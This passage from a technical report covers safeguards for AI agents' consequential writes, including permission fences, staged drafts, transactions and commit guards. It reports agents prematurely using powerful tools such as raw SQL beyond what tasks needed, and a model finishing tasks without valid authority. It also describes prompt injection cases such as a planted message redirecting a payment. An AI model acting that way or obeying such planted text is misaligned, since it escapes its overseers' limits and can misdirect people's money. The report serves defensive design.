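| Labels and instruction | 2.9% | 39.3% | 51.1% |

The labels halved premature use of the powerful tools but barely changed how often the model used one eventually. With labels alone, the model usually tried each ordinary tool once, got an error each time, and then used a powerful one. A retry would have avoided this, because every ordinary tool worked on the second call. The labels and the instruction worked better together, but the model still used a powerful tool in 39.3% of the tasks.

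A low rate of powerful tool use can also hide a failure to complete tasks. Without any labels or instruction, Claude Sonnet 4.6 used a powerful tool prematurely in only 1.5% of tasks, but it completed only 19.9% of tasks. It typically tried each ordinary tool once, then stopped and reported the errors. In a benefits office, this is better than using a powerful tool prematurely, but a clerk then has to finish the job.

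Training can teach a model to use only the authority a task needs, but the habit may not carry over to new settings. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and penalized it for using excess authority. On 500 held-out tasks of their own, the share of attempts that succeeded without excess authority rose from 64.36% to 98.48% in the best of three training runs. On Yang and colleagues' tasks, the trained model chose too much power 45.0% of the time, compared with 45.2% before training.

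Tu and Tu then trained the model on another 400 tasks, half of them modelled on Yang and colleagues' benchmark. The rate fell to 38.05%, and to 26.65% with an added instruction to use the least privilege. They recommend such training to supplement permission checks and sandboxes, not replace them, because it can't guarantee what the model will do.

All three studies used simulated or specially built environments, so their percentages don't show how often this happens in offices. They still make a strong case for withholding a powerful tool when a narrower one is enough. For example, if `update_bank_details` fails for a minute while the database restarts, an agent that also has `run_sql` may use that instead and bypass every check in the narrower tool.

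### How ToolFence sets limits for each task

A fixed rule like Brooker's has to be loose enough to allow every legitimate request. A tighter rule would allow only the payment the user asked for, but nobody can write one by hand for every request. *ToolFence* uses a language model to write the rules and ordinary software to apply them.

1. A separate model turns the user's request into a list of permissions before the agent reads any outside material. It sees only the request and trusted descriptions of the tools, so a hostile email can't influence it. Each permission names a tool and its effect, the number of uses, and the source of every sensitive value. Some values must match the request exactly, while others must come from the output of a particular tool.
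2. When the agent proposes a call, software with no model in it checks four things. The task must have reached the right stage, the evidence must support the values, the tool and its effect must be within the permitted scope, and at least one use must remain in the budget.
3. If the call passes, the software reserves one use before running it. A successful call spends that use, and a call that demonstrably didn't run gives it back. If the outcome is unknown, the use stays reserved until the software can establish what happened.
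4. If the call needs a permission that the first step left out, another isolated model reviews the request for it. After an approval, the agent has to propose the call again, and the software checks it like any other.

Suppose a user asks the agent to pay $100 to a company called BillPay. The first step creates permission for one transfer of $100 to BillPay. The agent then reads a planted message and proposes to send the $100 to Mallory instead. The software rejects this transfer because the recipient doesn't match. A fence that checked only the tool and the amount would have allowed it. Reading the message can't create a new permission. Once the agent has paid BillPay, a second transfer to BillPay would also fail, because the permission covered only one.

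On AgentDojo, with Qwen3-max, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 21.2% to 0%. The share of tasks completed when there was no attack fell from 66.3% to 64.3%. Two other defences, CaMeL and AttriGuard, also reached 0% on AgentDojo, but the three differed on harder tests. When attackers hid instructions in tool descriptions, ToolFence reduced the attack success rate from 38.1% to 6.1%, compared with 12.3% for CaMeL and 16.4% for AttriGuard.

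Attacks spread over many steps were much harder to stop. On AgentLAB, a benchmark of such attacks, 29.4% still succeeded with Qwen3-max, down from 76.3%, and 38.3% succeeded with Llama 3.3-70B. An attacker can plant false records that make a harmful step look necessary to the task, and the reviewing model may then approve too broad a permission. The attack texts were prepared in advance against a different model, so an attacker who could adapt to this defence might do better.

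Checking where values come from accounts for much of the protection. In a test with Llama 3.3-70B, removing that check raised the attack success rate from 5.1% to 24.0%. Removing the review step left security about the same but reduced the share of tasks completed under attack from 44.3% to 35.8%, lower than with no defence. The first step evidently misses permissions that legitimate tasks need.

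A further test ran 285 unauthorised calls against the limits, adding one limit at a time. Checking only the tool let 254 through. Adding a check on the source of the values reduced this to 231, a check on the stage to 118, and a limit on the number of uses to five. The limits didn't reject any of the 227 legitimate calls. The large drops from the last two limits are weaker evidence than they seem, because the test set included many calls written to break the rules on stage and number.

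The five remaining calls all came from one task, in which the user's own request gave the attacker's account as a new landlord's, so the value came from the right source. The benefits office faces the same difficulty with a forged letter. A fence can confirm that the account number came from the letter, but that doesn't show whether the claimant wrote the letter.

### Cloudflare's move from reading to writing

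Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, uses a simpler fence internally. In *WriteGuard*, Roe-Meschke and Johnson describe how its staff connected their agents to 27 MCP servers for systems such as issue tracking and code storage. All the servers were read-only at first. As staff asked for tools that could make changes, the company built a shared layer, also called WriteGuard, that can label, log or block a call before the tool's code runs.

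In Cloudflare's WriteGuard, each tool belongs to one of four risk tiers: read-only, minimal impact, contained write and critical. An agent can read a proposed code change without intervention. If it comments on the change, WriteGuard adds a label identifying the agent and records the call in an audit log. WriteGuard blocks the tool that merges the change into the main code, because a merge usually triggers a deployment and Cloudflare wants a person to make that decision. Cloudflare chose a shared layer because building the same controls into every server would take more work and give inconsistent results. It did not rely on controls in the agent software because they vary between programs and users can switch them off.

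Roe-Meschke and Johnson introduce WriteGuard with an imagined case in which an employee's agent closes thousands of tickets in an afternoon. As they describe it, WriteGuard would make the cleanup easier, since its labels distinguish the agent's changes from the employee's. But it might not prevent the incident, because it allows contained writes, such as updating a field on a ticket, and they mention no limit on the number of calls. Their sample configuration also treats sending an email as a contained write, although Waghmare and Sufi would class an email to an outsider as irreversible.

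Roe-Meschke and Johnson report no figures on errors prevented or legitimate work blocked, and the customer version is still in private beta. Their account shows that a large company found this arrangement practical enough to use, but not how well it works. The benefits office could sensibly follow the same order, starting its agent with `read_case` and `search_documents`, then adding writes one at a time as it finishes the fence for each.

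### A complete fence for `update_bank_details`

In the invented office, the tool takes three arguments: the case number, the new account number and the reference of the letter requesting the change. The tool accepts a call only if all of these rules hold.

1. The call comes from the office's agent through the gateway and contains only the three arguments.
2. The case is open and in the agent's queue.
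3. The letter is in the office's archive, belongs to the same case and arrived within the past 30 days.
4. The new account number appears in the archived text of the letter, digit for digit, and has a valid format.
5. No other claimant uses that account.
6. The claimant has passed an identity check since the letter arrived.
7. The agent has opened the letter during the current task.
8. Nobody has changed the bank details on this case in the past 30 days.
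9. All the agent's sessions together have made fewer than 40 such changes today.

If every rule holds, the tool stores the change as a draft. If a rule fails, or the tool can't look up a fact it needs, it rejects the call, changes nothing and logs the attempt. It also reports the failed rule to the agent and passes the case to a clerk.

The facts that the rules check must come from records the agent can't alter. If the agent could record a passed identity check or move a case into its own queue, it could satisfy the fence by first changing the facts. The tool must also reserve a place in the daily count before it stores a draft. Otherwise, two sessions running at once could both take the fortieth place.

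Suppose case 4471 is in the queue, and letter L-902 asks the office to pay the claimant into account 30417752. She has passed the identity check. The agent has opened the letter and has made 12 changes so far that day.

| Call | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| `update_bank_details(4471, 30417752, L-902)` | Accepted as a draft | Every rule holds |
| `update_bank_details(4471, 30417725, L-902)` | Rejected | The agent has swapped the last two digits, so the number isn't in the letter (rule 4) |
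| `update_bank_details(5120, 30417752, L-902)` | Rejected | The letter belongs to case 4471, not case 5120 (rule 3) |

Rule 4 catches the swapped digits, which a limit on the agent's queue would miss. The rule works only if the archived text is accurate. If the scanner misread the letter, the agent would copy the same wrong number and the call would pass. A forged letter would also pass rules 3 and 4, so the identity check is the main defence against fraud.

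The fence will also block some legitimate changes. Rule 5 will block couples who share an account if both claim benefits, and rule 8 will block someone who changes banks twice in a month. The office can accept this if clerks have time for the extra cases. If they don't, it should loosen those two rules before loosening rule 4 or rule 6, which protect against the errors most likely to send money to the wrong person.

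## Holding writes as drafts until they are committed

After the fence on `update_bank_details` accepts a call, the new account number still has to be stored somewhere until the office commits it. It can be stored in the system of record under a pending status, in a queue outside that system, or in a separate copy of the data. The choice affects who can see the draft and what the agent can do before the commit.

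### Where a draft can wait

The simplest option is a draft status inside the system of record. On GitHub, which hosts software projects, a pull request keeps proposed code changes out of the main code unless someone merges them. GitHub recommends pull requests for agents that write code so that a person can review the changes. In the hypothetical benefits office, the equivalent would be a pending row stored beside the current account number.

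A draft status works only if every program that reads the record takes it into account. If the payment run uses the newest account number on file, it will pay into a pending one. An office with one database and a few programs can check for this fairly easily. Checking takes much more work where dozens of reports and other agencies' systems read the same tables. Some older software has no status field and no way to add one.

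A queue of pending actions leaves the system of record unchanged until they are carried out. GitHub Agentic Workflows, a product for running agents on software projects, queues all of an agent's writes, even pull requests. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains that the agent can read from GitHub while it runs but can only add its writes to a buffer. After the agent exits, ordinary software drops any kind of write that the workflow's author hasn't allowed, enforces limits such as three pull requests per run, and removes secrets and unwanted web addresses. A separate job then carries out the remaining writes.

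GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* (2026) requires that only this separate job can use the write credentials. An agent that follows a planted instruction can therefore request a bad write but can't carry it out. GitHub describes using this arrangement for documentation that spans several projects. The agent produces a file listing the pull requests, comments and other items it wants, and the job creates them.

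According to the specification, an agent may still produce text that looks legitimate but is wrong for the context. A queue doesn't guarantee that a person will notice the error. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* says that some workflows publish content or merge pull requests automatically, depending on their configuration. GitHub's "staged mode" previews what the agent would have written without writing anything, so it differs from write staging. GitHub's *Staged Mode* suggests running a new workflow this way on real events until the output looks right. The benefits office could sensibly do the same before its agent's first live week.

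Queues suit systems that have no draft status, because the job that applies the writes needs only ordinary access. The main drawback is delay, which rules out a queue if a clerk needs the new value while the claimant is still on the phone. Some queued writes can also succeed while others fail. GitHub lets an agent make one write run only if an earlier one succeeded, but it doesn't roll back the earlier write if the later one fails.

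The remaining option is a branch, a separate version of the data that starts from the current state. The agent makes its changes there, and someone then merges the branch into the main data or drops it. *Zeta-Lite*, a small database that runs in a web browser, works this way. An agent can also rebase a branch, which moves its starting point to the latest main data, so that a long task doesn't have to start over when the facts change (*Zeta-Lite*, 2026). The database's developers use branches in a companion system that stores an agent's memories, but those memories are the agent's own data, not a record that other people rely on.

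If a database can't branch, the alternatives are poor. The office could save the whole database before each task and restore it after a failure, but Waghmare and Sufi found that this can erase work colleagues did in the meantime. It could also copy the relevant rows into a scratch table and reconcile them by hand, which is error-prone.

Databases that offer branches may not cope with many at once. In *Agentic Data Environments* (2026), DAPLab's researchers tested Neon, Xata, Tiger, Dolt and PostgreSQL on a benchmark in which agents repeatedly create a branch, change it and evaluate the result. None of the five completed it, even at a modest scale. *BranchBench* (2026) attributes the difficulty partly to the design of traditional databases, which separate users working on one line of changes, whereas a single agent may try many alternative versions. The benchmark calls for hundreds or thousands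 of short-lived branches, but the benefits office makes only 200 consequential changes a week, so the result matters little to it.

A more serious limit for the office is that a branch holds only data, so dropping it can't recall a letter already sent. The office also needs a reliable way to decide what to merge. *Fork, Explore, Commit* (2026) describes a file system whose branches commit automatically when a task succeeds and disappear when it fails. This suits code that has good tests, but the same rule would commit a wrong but valid account number because it would cause no error.

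For the invented office, pending rows are probably the best choice for bank details and awards, and a queue for letters. A branch would be more useful for a task that updates thousands of rows together, such as recalculating every award after the rates change.

### Settling several writes together with Atomix

Some writes make sense only as a group. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reserves a flight, a hotel and a car, then emails a confirmation. If the flight reservation failed but the email still goes out, the traveller has a confirmation for a flight that was never booked. Atomix, a research prototype, groups such writes into a transaction and decides when they may all become final. Each tool has an adapter, a short piece of code that records what the tool reads and what it may change.

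A transaction goes through four steps.

1. The agent calls its tools, and the adapters record every resource involved. Some tools run immediately, while others wait.
2. When no calls are outstanding, the orchestrator, which is the program that runs the agent, seals the transaction. From then on, any attempt to add a read or a write aborts it.
3. The sealed transaction waits until earlier work on the same resources has finished.
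4. Atomix commits the transaction or aborts it.

The adapter also assigns each effect to a class, which determines whether the tool runs straight away. There are three main classes.

| Effect class | Examples | Before commit | At commit | If the transaction aborts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Database writes, file edits, refundable purchases | The tool runs at once | Atomix accepts the effect as final | Atomix runs a compensating action |
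| Bufferable | Writes to local files or to memory | The tool waits | The tool runs | Atomix discards the call |
| Irreversible | Emails, transfers, physical actions | The tool waits | The tool runs | Atomix discards the call |

Treating database writes as reversible is a problem for a system of record. These writes take effect immediately, so the overnight payment run could pick up a wrong account number before Atomix aborts the transaction and restores the old one. The benefits office would have to write adapters that treat `update_bank_details` and `change_award` as bufferable, so the current values stay in force until the transaction commits.

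The rule for step 3 depends on the order of the work. Atomix gives each piece of work a number, called an epoch, that rises over time. For a transaction *T*, let *R(T)* be the set of resources that it read or may change, and let *e(T)* be the highest epoch among its recorded reads and effects. Each resource *r* also has a frontier. The orchestrator raises the frontier to a given epoch only when every transaction on that resource with a lower epoch has committed or aborted. *T* may commit only if

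*frontier(r) ≥ e(T)* for every *r* in *R(T)*.

A transaction may commit only when no earlier work remains on anything it read or may change. Suppose transaction 12 changes the award on case 4471 while transaction 11, from another session, is still changing the same case. The frontier for the case can't rise above 11, so transaction 12 waits. Once transaction 11 finishes, the orchestrator can raise the frontier to 12. Unfinished work on other cases doesn't delay transaction 12. Even after the frontier rises, Atomix aborts and retries transaction 12 if a value it relied on has changed.

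The rule orders transactions but doesn't check whether their contents make sense. In one of Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, Atomix committed all 22 invalid transactions, but committed none once they added a check of the contents just before commit. Atomix provides a place for such a check, but the organisation has to write it.

### How Atomix performed when tools failed

Mohammadi and colleagues tested recovery on 30 simulated customer-service tasks for a retailer, with GPT-4.1 as the agent. They gave each tool call a 30% chance of a fault, such as a timeout or a reply lost after the tool had acted. A run counted as a clean success only if the agent completed the task and left no stray or duplicate changes.

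Atomix reached 57% clean success, while six of the seven alternatives reached 0–7%. The seventh, checkpoint replay, which restores the agent's saved state and repeats the steps, reached 53%. That is a statistical tie, with 16 tasks compared with 17 for Atomix. The two also tied in a larger comparison of 114 runs each, with a 10% fault rate.

Mohammadi and colleagues deliberately chose a severe fault rate of 30% and don't present it as typical of real tools. When they injected faults in bursts, at an overall rate of about 12%, Atomix succeeded in 67% of tasks, compared with 60% for an agent without transactions. How much an organisation would gain therefore depends heavily on how its tools fail.

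Checkpoint replay did much worse at holding back messages. The test included an email in the task and made the transaction fail for one of five reasons, including a timeout and a veto just before commit. Each method had 500 chances to send an email that it should have withheld.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Try-confirm-cancel | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
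| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Compensation after a failure | 400 |
| No transactions | 500 |
| Atomix with the email in the wrong class | 300 |

Every method also sent all 500 emails that it should have sent, so Atomix didn't get its zero by blocking everything. Two older methods did equally well but took more code. One was try-confirm-cancel, in which each tool has one step that makes a provisional change and others that confirm or cancel it. It took about 50 lines per tool in this experiment, and the other method, which uses locks, took about 30, compared with 17 for Atomix. The result is good evidence for holding an email until commit, whichever method is used. The researchers wrote their own versions of the alternatives, so the test doesn't show how commercial products would perform.

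In the last row of the table, email was put in the wrong class, and Atomix released 60% of the messages it should have held. The software cannot correct this error because it gets the class only from the adapter. An office that uses such a system should test its letter and payment tools by making a transaction fail on purpose and checking that nothing was sent.

Atomix also can't guarantee that two irreversible actions will either both happen or both not happen. If a transaction includes a payment and a letter, Atomix releases them one after the other. If the payment goes out but the letter then fails repeatedly, Atomix stops and records which action succeeded. A guarantee would require the payment and postal systems to support a shared commit procedure, and most outside services don't.

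### Checking a whole task with Cordon

A series of writes can be harmful even when each one looks harmless. *Cordon* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that investigates a system failure. The agent reads a log that contains a secret key, summarises it, and prepares a message about it for the team's chat channel. Reading logs and notifying the team are both normal parts of the job, so a check on each call would probably allow them. The harm comes from the secret passing from the log into the message.

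Cordon holds all of a task's effects until it can check them together. Changes to files go into shadow state, a private version of the files where only that task's agent can read the changes. Messages and other outside actions go into an outbox. Each outbox entry records the destination, the content, the earlier results the content came from, and whether the agent has authority to send it. The entry also has an idempotency key to prevent Cordon from sending the same message twice after a crash.

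Before a task commits, Cordon compares the staged files and the outbox with the user's current intent, the agent's authority and the organisation's policy. The task can commit only if it passes this check, all the outside actions are still in the outbox, and Cordon can still restore the changed files. When the task commits, Cordon moves the files into the real workspace and releases the approved messages. If the task fails the check, Cordon discards the file changes and blocks the messages. In the example, Cordon has recorded that the chat message came from a log containing a secret, so it can block the message even if the summary has reworded the secret.

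Chen and colleagues tested Cordon on 45 workflows, each with a risky effect. In one, a routine-looking helper command adds data to a file that controls remote logins. In another, a cleanup command stays within its permitted folder but deletes a large number of files. An unprotected agent carried out the risky effect in all 45 workflows. Existing kinds of defence stopped 14, missed 26, and detected the other five only after the damage was done. Cordon stopped all 45 before commit.

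This comparison probably exaggerates Cordon's advantage. The researchers built the workflows around the kinds of risk that Cordon's rules cover, and they also wrote the stand-ins for existing defences. Each workflow seems to have been run with only one kind of defence, although a careful organisation would use several together. The result shows that Cordon can apply its rules across a whole task, but not what share of real failures those rules would catch. On subsets of two standard benchmarks with no planted risks, agents did about as well with Cordon as without it, so it doesn't seem to hinder ordinary work.

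Cordon also appeared to save time. The average task in the 45 workflows took 24.6–27.9% less time with Cordon than with no protection, excluding waits for approval. The agents used 23.6–28.4% fewer tokens, the units of text that a model processes. Chen and colleagues attribute the savings to runs that Cordon cut short. An unprotected agent often continued through a long unsafe sequence, and each step required another call to the model.

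Model calls fell furthest, from 162 to 119, in the version of the test that approved every risky action, so refusals can't fully explain the saving. An office shouldn't expect a similar saving on routine address changes, which contain no unsafe sequence to cut short. The saving also disappeared once the researchers counted approval waits, unless the test rejected the risky actions. Approving every risky action raised the average task time by 22.7%, from 25.55 to 31.35 seconds.

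In 15 trials with scripted mistakes, Cordon discarded the staged changes in a median of about four milliseconds and left nothing behind. The agent could continue correctly every time. Restoring the files with Git, a version-control tool, left a median of 73 differences because Git ignored files it hadn't been tracking. Cordon can discard only changes made through its mediated path.

### What the agent sees while its writes wait

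An agent must be able to read its own drafts. If it edits a file twice and the second edit starts from the official version, the first edit is lost. Cordon avoids this by showing the agent its shadow files. In the benefits office, an agent that could see only the official award might conclude that its change had failed and submit it again. If it could see only the draft, it might tell the claimant that the new amount was already in force. So `read_case` should return both values and label the pending one.

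A tool that hasn't run yet can't return a real result, so the agent gets a placeholder. Atomix returns a message that a held email is in the queue. GitHub returns an identifier for each request, which confirms only that it has recorded the request. GitHub can also give the agent a temporary number for something that doesn't exist yet. For example, an agent can request a new entry in Jira, a task-tracking system, and use the temporary number to add a comment to it. The job that later carries out the requests replaces the temporary number with the real one.

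The wording of these replies matters because the agent plans its next step from them. If the reply is "success", the agent may treat the change as done. "Saved as a draft, current award unchanged" is longer but much harder to misread.

An agent can't finish a task that depends on information that doesn't exist until after the commit, such as a payment reference or the bank's response to a new account number. *Chain agentic workflows together*, a guide by the software consultancy SSW, describes a workflow that creates a list of tasks on GitHub and then does them. GitHub creates the tasks only after the agent has finished, so SSW puts the work in a second workflow. This adds some delay, but the second agent starts from committed facts.

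Other agents shouldn't build on a draft. If one agent drafts a higher award and another uses it to calculate a rent subsidy, rejecting the draft makes the subsidy wrong. Atomix prevents this between its own transactions by making the later one wait, though outside programs can still read any effect that Atomix has run early. Drafts can be visible to people, who can understand that a change is provisional. Showing a clerk on the phone that an award change is pending can keep them from starting a second one.

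### One award change and its letter

Suppose a claimant at the invented benefits office writes that her rent has gone up, which raises her award from $620 to $665 a month under the rules. The agent has to change the award and send her a letter about it. With pending rows for awards and a queue for letters, the work would go as follows.

1. The agent calls `change_award` for case 4471 with the new amount. The call passes the fence, and the staging layer saves $665 as a pending row called D-81. It replies that the award is still $620.
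2. The agent calls `send_letter` with a notice of the new amount and marks the letter as dependent on D-81. The staging layer puts the letter in the queue and replies that it hasn't sent it.
3. The agent finishes, and the staging layer seals the award change and the letter as one bundle. If the agent later finds a mistake, it has to withdraw the bundle and submit a new one.
4. The bundle waits for earlier changes to the same case to finish and for a caseworker to make a decision. If a payment falls due that night, the payment run reads the official row and pays $620.
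5. If the caseworker approves the bundle, the software confirms that the facts behind it haven't changed. The database then makes $665 official and marks the letter as ready to send. A separate program posts the letter.

| Stage | Official award | What the agent can read | Letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the task | $620 | $620 | Doesn't exist |
| While the bundle waits | $620 | $620 in force, $665 pending | Waits in the queue |
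| After approval and commit | $665 | $665 in force | Goes to the claimant |
| After a rejection | $620 | $620 in force, change rejected | Never leaves the office |

The office should keep the letter queue in the same database as the awards. The database can then make both changes in step 5 as a single transaction, so a crash can't leave one without the other. Software engineers call this a transactional outbox, and Mohammadi and colleagues regard it as the closest equivalent in production systems to their own method for holding emails. If the printing service fails, the letter stays in the queue and the program tries again. An idempotency key prevents a second copy if the printing service checks it.

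Sealing the award change and the letter together also keeps the caseworker from approving one without the other. If they were separate drafts, she could reject the award change but overlook the letter, and the claimant would be promised money that would not be paid.

Staging delays correct changes as well as wrong ones. If the new award applies to the payment due that night and the caseworker approves it the next morning, the claimant has already received $45 too little. The office then has to pay her the difference, so the caseworker should decide on award changes before the payment run whenever possible.

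## Checking a draft again at the moment of commit

Staging gives people time to notice an error in a draft, but the facts behind the draft can change in the meantime. Suppose the agent in the invented benefits office reads case 4471 on Monday morning and finds a monthly income of $1,100. It drafts an increase in the award from $620 to $665 to cover the claimant's higher rent, and a caseworker approves it late that afternoon. The office freezes awards during the overnight payment run, so the commit waits until 9:00 on Tuesday. At 8:30 a clerk corrects the claimant's income to $1,200, which reduces the right award to $635 under the office's rules. If the draft commits as approved, the claimant will get $30 a month too much, even though the agent and the caseworker both worked correctly from the file they saw.

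Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. *Mind the Gap* (2025) describes it in language-model agents and suggests merging a tool that checks with the tool that acts, so that no time passes between them. That works when the agent acts at once. The office can't merge the two steps because a person has to review the draft between Monday's reading and Tuesday's commit, so it has to check again when it commits.

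### Three commit guards

A commit guard is an automatic check, made as the database applies a write, that the conditions for the write still hold. The office can add one to the command that changes the award:

```sql
UPDATE cases SET award = 665
WHERE case_id = 4471 AND <guard>
```

The database tests the condition and changes the record in a single statement. If the condition is false, it changes nothing and reports that it updated no rows. For now, this example assumes that the income, rent and award are all in one record, whose version number rises whenever any field changes. The office could replace `<guard>` with any of three conditions.

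| Guard | Condition | Income corrected | New phone number on this case | New note on another case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global guard: nothing at all has changed | `(SELECT last_value FROM change_count) = 90210` | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
| Version guard: this record hasn't changed | `version = 17` | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| Fact guard: the facts behind the write still hold | `status = 'open' AND award = 620 AND income = 1100 AND rent = 900` | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

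The office makes about 200 changes every working day, so the global guard is useless for a draft that waits overnight, and the choice is between the other two guards.

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference with an £80 refund awaiting approval under a £100 limit. If the limit falls to £90, the record has a new version but the refund is still allowed. The refund is no longer allowed if the limit falls to £50 or another worker has already paid it. A good fact guard therefore tests whether the refund is within the current limit, not whether the limit is still £100. In the office, the equivalent test is whether the rules still give $665 for the current income and rent.

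The prototype gave the intended answer in all 210,000 test runs, but the runs repeated only 15 cases, and its developers had written both the conditions and the expected answers. The test shows that software can apply such conditions, but not that an organisation will think of the right ones.

### How much harmless work each guard stops

Zheng, Long and colleagues compared the three guards directly in *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, a study first released in September 2026 and since revised. Their benchmark, ShiftGuard, has sixteen infrastructure operations, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file and disabling a former employee's account. Each operation has a list of conditions that must hold. For example, the software may delete a file only if nothing refers to it, policy allows the deletion, the file's integrity status is in order and nobody has deleted it already.

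Zheng and colleagues paired harmful changes with harmless ones. In one pair, a data snapshot is waiting for promotion. The harmful change marks its validation as failed, and the harmless one updates an audit field. Both raise the record's version from 17 to 18. They ran the operations on PostgreSQL, a widely used database, and had a second program make its change between the check and the write. A separate checker then used the database's log to determine whether each completed write was safe.

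| Method | Unsafe writes, of all attempts | Blocked after a harmless change | Safe completion, of all attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guard | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Check first, then write separately | 45.5% | 0% | 54.5% |
| Global guard | 0% | 100% | 29.0% |
| Version guard | 0% | 80% | 38.1% |
| Fact guard | 0% | 0% | 74.4% |

Each method was tested in 3,520 scripted attempts, of which 1,600 included a harmful change, 1,600 a harmless one and 320 no change. Checking first and writing separately did no better than not checking, because the change always came between the two steps. When the other programs wrote at random times, checking and writing separately led to unsafe writes in at most 0.2% of attempts, so an office that checks this way could easily go months without noticing the flaw.

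The 80% figure depends on the design of the test. The version guard blocked every attempt when a harmless change altered the record in question, which was true of 1,280 of the 1,600 harmless changes, and none when the change altered something else. In a later test with sixteen competing programs, it needlessly blocked 4.8% of attempts when 10% of the changes were harmless and 45.5% when 70% were. To predict its own rate, the benefits office would need to count how often a case file changes for unrelated reasons.

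The fact guard's 74.4% is also better than it looks, because a guard should stop many of the attempts that follow a harmful change. All three guards had the same safe-completion rate after harmful changes, so the differences between them come entirely from cases where the change was harmless.

### When the model supplies the version number

Besides the scripted attempts, which didn't involve a model, Zheng and colleagues replayed 3,456 proposals from three small open models. Each proposal included the version number the model expected the record to have. When the version guard relied on that number, 4.9% of the decisions led to unsafe writes, compared with none when it used the number the software had recorded at the time of the read.

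Most of the errors came from one model, Phi-4-mini. In 43.7% of its proposals, it gave a different version number from the one it had read. Suppose the agent in the benefits office reads version 17 but writes 18 in its call. The income correction then raises the record to version 18, the numbers match, and the database accepts the outdated award.

Two larger models, with 27 and 31 billion parameters, caused unsafe writes in 1.1% and 0.1% of decisions. The study didn't include any frontier models, which may well copy version numbers more reliably. But the staging layer can easily record the version number whenever the agent reads a case, so there is little reason to rely on any model to copy it.

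### Conditions missing from the list

A fact guard protects only the facts that someone has listed. Zheng and colleagues tested five hazards that their lists left out, and the fact guard let every one through in all 20 trials. The global and version guards blocked the three hazards that changed the record itself, such as the expiry of an approval. No guard caught the two that changed other tables. In one, a new job had started using a file due for deletion, and in the other, a pool of machines had run out of quota.

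The office can combine the fact guard with the version guard to catch some of these omissions. If the listed facts hold but the version has changed, the software commits the draft only if every changed field is on a short list of harmless fields, such as phone numbers. Otherwise it returns the draft to a caseworker. This still returns some drafts that were safe to commit, but far fewer than a version guard alone would.

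Facts in other tables are harder to protect. If the office keeps incomes in a separate table, correcting an income won't change the version of the award record. A lookup added to the guard will catch the correction only if it has already been committed. In ShiftGuard, a lookup stopped every deletion when another program had already committed a new reference to the file. When that program was still committing the reference, the lookup missed it in all 100 trials. Making both programs lock the file's record before checking or changing anything prevented all 100 unsafe deletions and raised the median deletion time from 2.10 to 2.31 milliseconds. In the office, the program that corrects incomes and the program that commits awards would both have to lock case 4471 first.

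Two drafts can also conflict when they change different records but draw on the same limit. *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems* (Peng and Wu, 2026) describes a team that has spent 9 of its 10 budget credits. Two agents each request a one-credit transfer from a different account. Either transfer alone would stay within the budget, but both would bring spending to 11. Similarly, two approved hardship grants of $200 each could overdraw a fund that has $300 left.

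The office can check the balance again at commit, in the same transaction that deducts the grant, or it can reserve the money when the caseworker approves the grant. While the draft waits, a reservation keeps the approval valid but prevents anyone else from using that money.

### What an approval has to cover

A caseworker may also withdraw her approval before the commit. If the office stores approvals outside the case record, the version number and the facts about the claimant will still match. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*, therefore argues that the system should check both the approval and the record at the moment of the write.

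Santos-Grueiro examined 17 published security flaws in three agent products, all since fixed. In 12 of them, the product did something that the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the approval screen hadn't shown. In the other five, something changed after the approval. For example, one product ran a script whose contents had changed since the user approved it. Santos-Grueiro selected flaws of this kind, so the study doesn't show how common they are.

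An approval needs to identify exactly what the person accepted. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing the approval as a record with a hash, a short code calculated from the draft's content. Changing a single digit of the draft produces a different hash, so the software can detect any edit made after the approval. For the award change, the record might contain the following.

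| Part of the approval | Value for case 4471 | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Hash of the $665 award and the full letter | Someone edits the draft after the approval |
| Target | `change_award` on case 4471 | The agent uses the approval for another case or tool |
| Facts and rules | Income $1,100, rent $900, current benefit rules | The draft commits after its justification has changed |
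| Time window | Ends at noon on Tuesday | An old approval stays usable for weeks |
| Number of uses | One | A second write relies on the same approval |

The time window mainly protects against changes in conditions that nobody listed, which become more likely the longer a draft waits. Ending it at noon on Tuesday gives the office a few hours to deal with a delayed commit. A longer window would reduce repeat approvals but increase the risk of acting on old facts.

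All these parts have to come from the same approval. Suppose a case has two approvals. One is still valid but relies on the old income. The other relies on the new income, but a supervisor has withdrawn that approval. If the software checks separately for a valid approval and for an approval with the new income, both checks will pass, even though no valid approval relies on the new income.

Existing tools do only part of this checking. According to Santos-Grueiro, LangChain's approval feature matches decisions to waiting calls by their position in a list. It doesn't reread the approval or any outside facts before running the tool. The OpenAI Agents SDK ties a decision to a particular call and its arguments.

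The office shouldn't rely on the agent to notice a withdrawn approval either. In Santos-Grueiro's tests, Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 30 of 36 tasks without valid authority when it got no signal that anything had changed, and none when it received a notice.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested their records by reconstructing them from 271,035 logged items from code review, translation and writing assistance. They didn't compare the design with a working approval system. The case for it rests on its logic, and no one has yet measured how many errors it prevents.

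### Why a retry can write twice

Even after a draft passes every check, the commit program may send the write request and get no reply. The request may have failed, or the reply may have been lost after the write went through. If the write went through, setting the award to $665 again does no harm, and the fact guard would block the repeat anyway because the award is no longer $620. But repeating a one-off back payment of $45 would send the money twice.

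Reading the record before retrying prevents only some duplicate payments. Suppose the payment request times out at 9:00, and the program finds no payment at 9:01 and sends the request again. If the original request was only slow and completes at 9:02, the claimant is paid twice.

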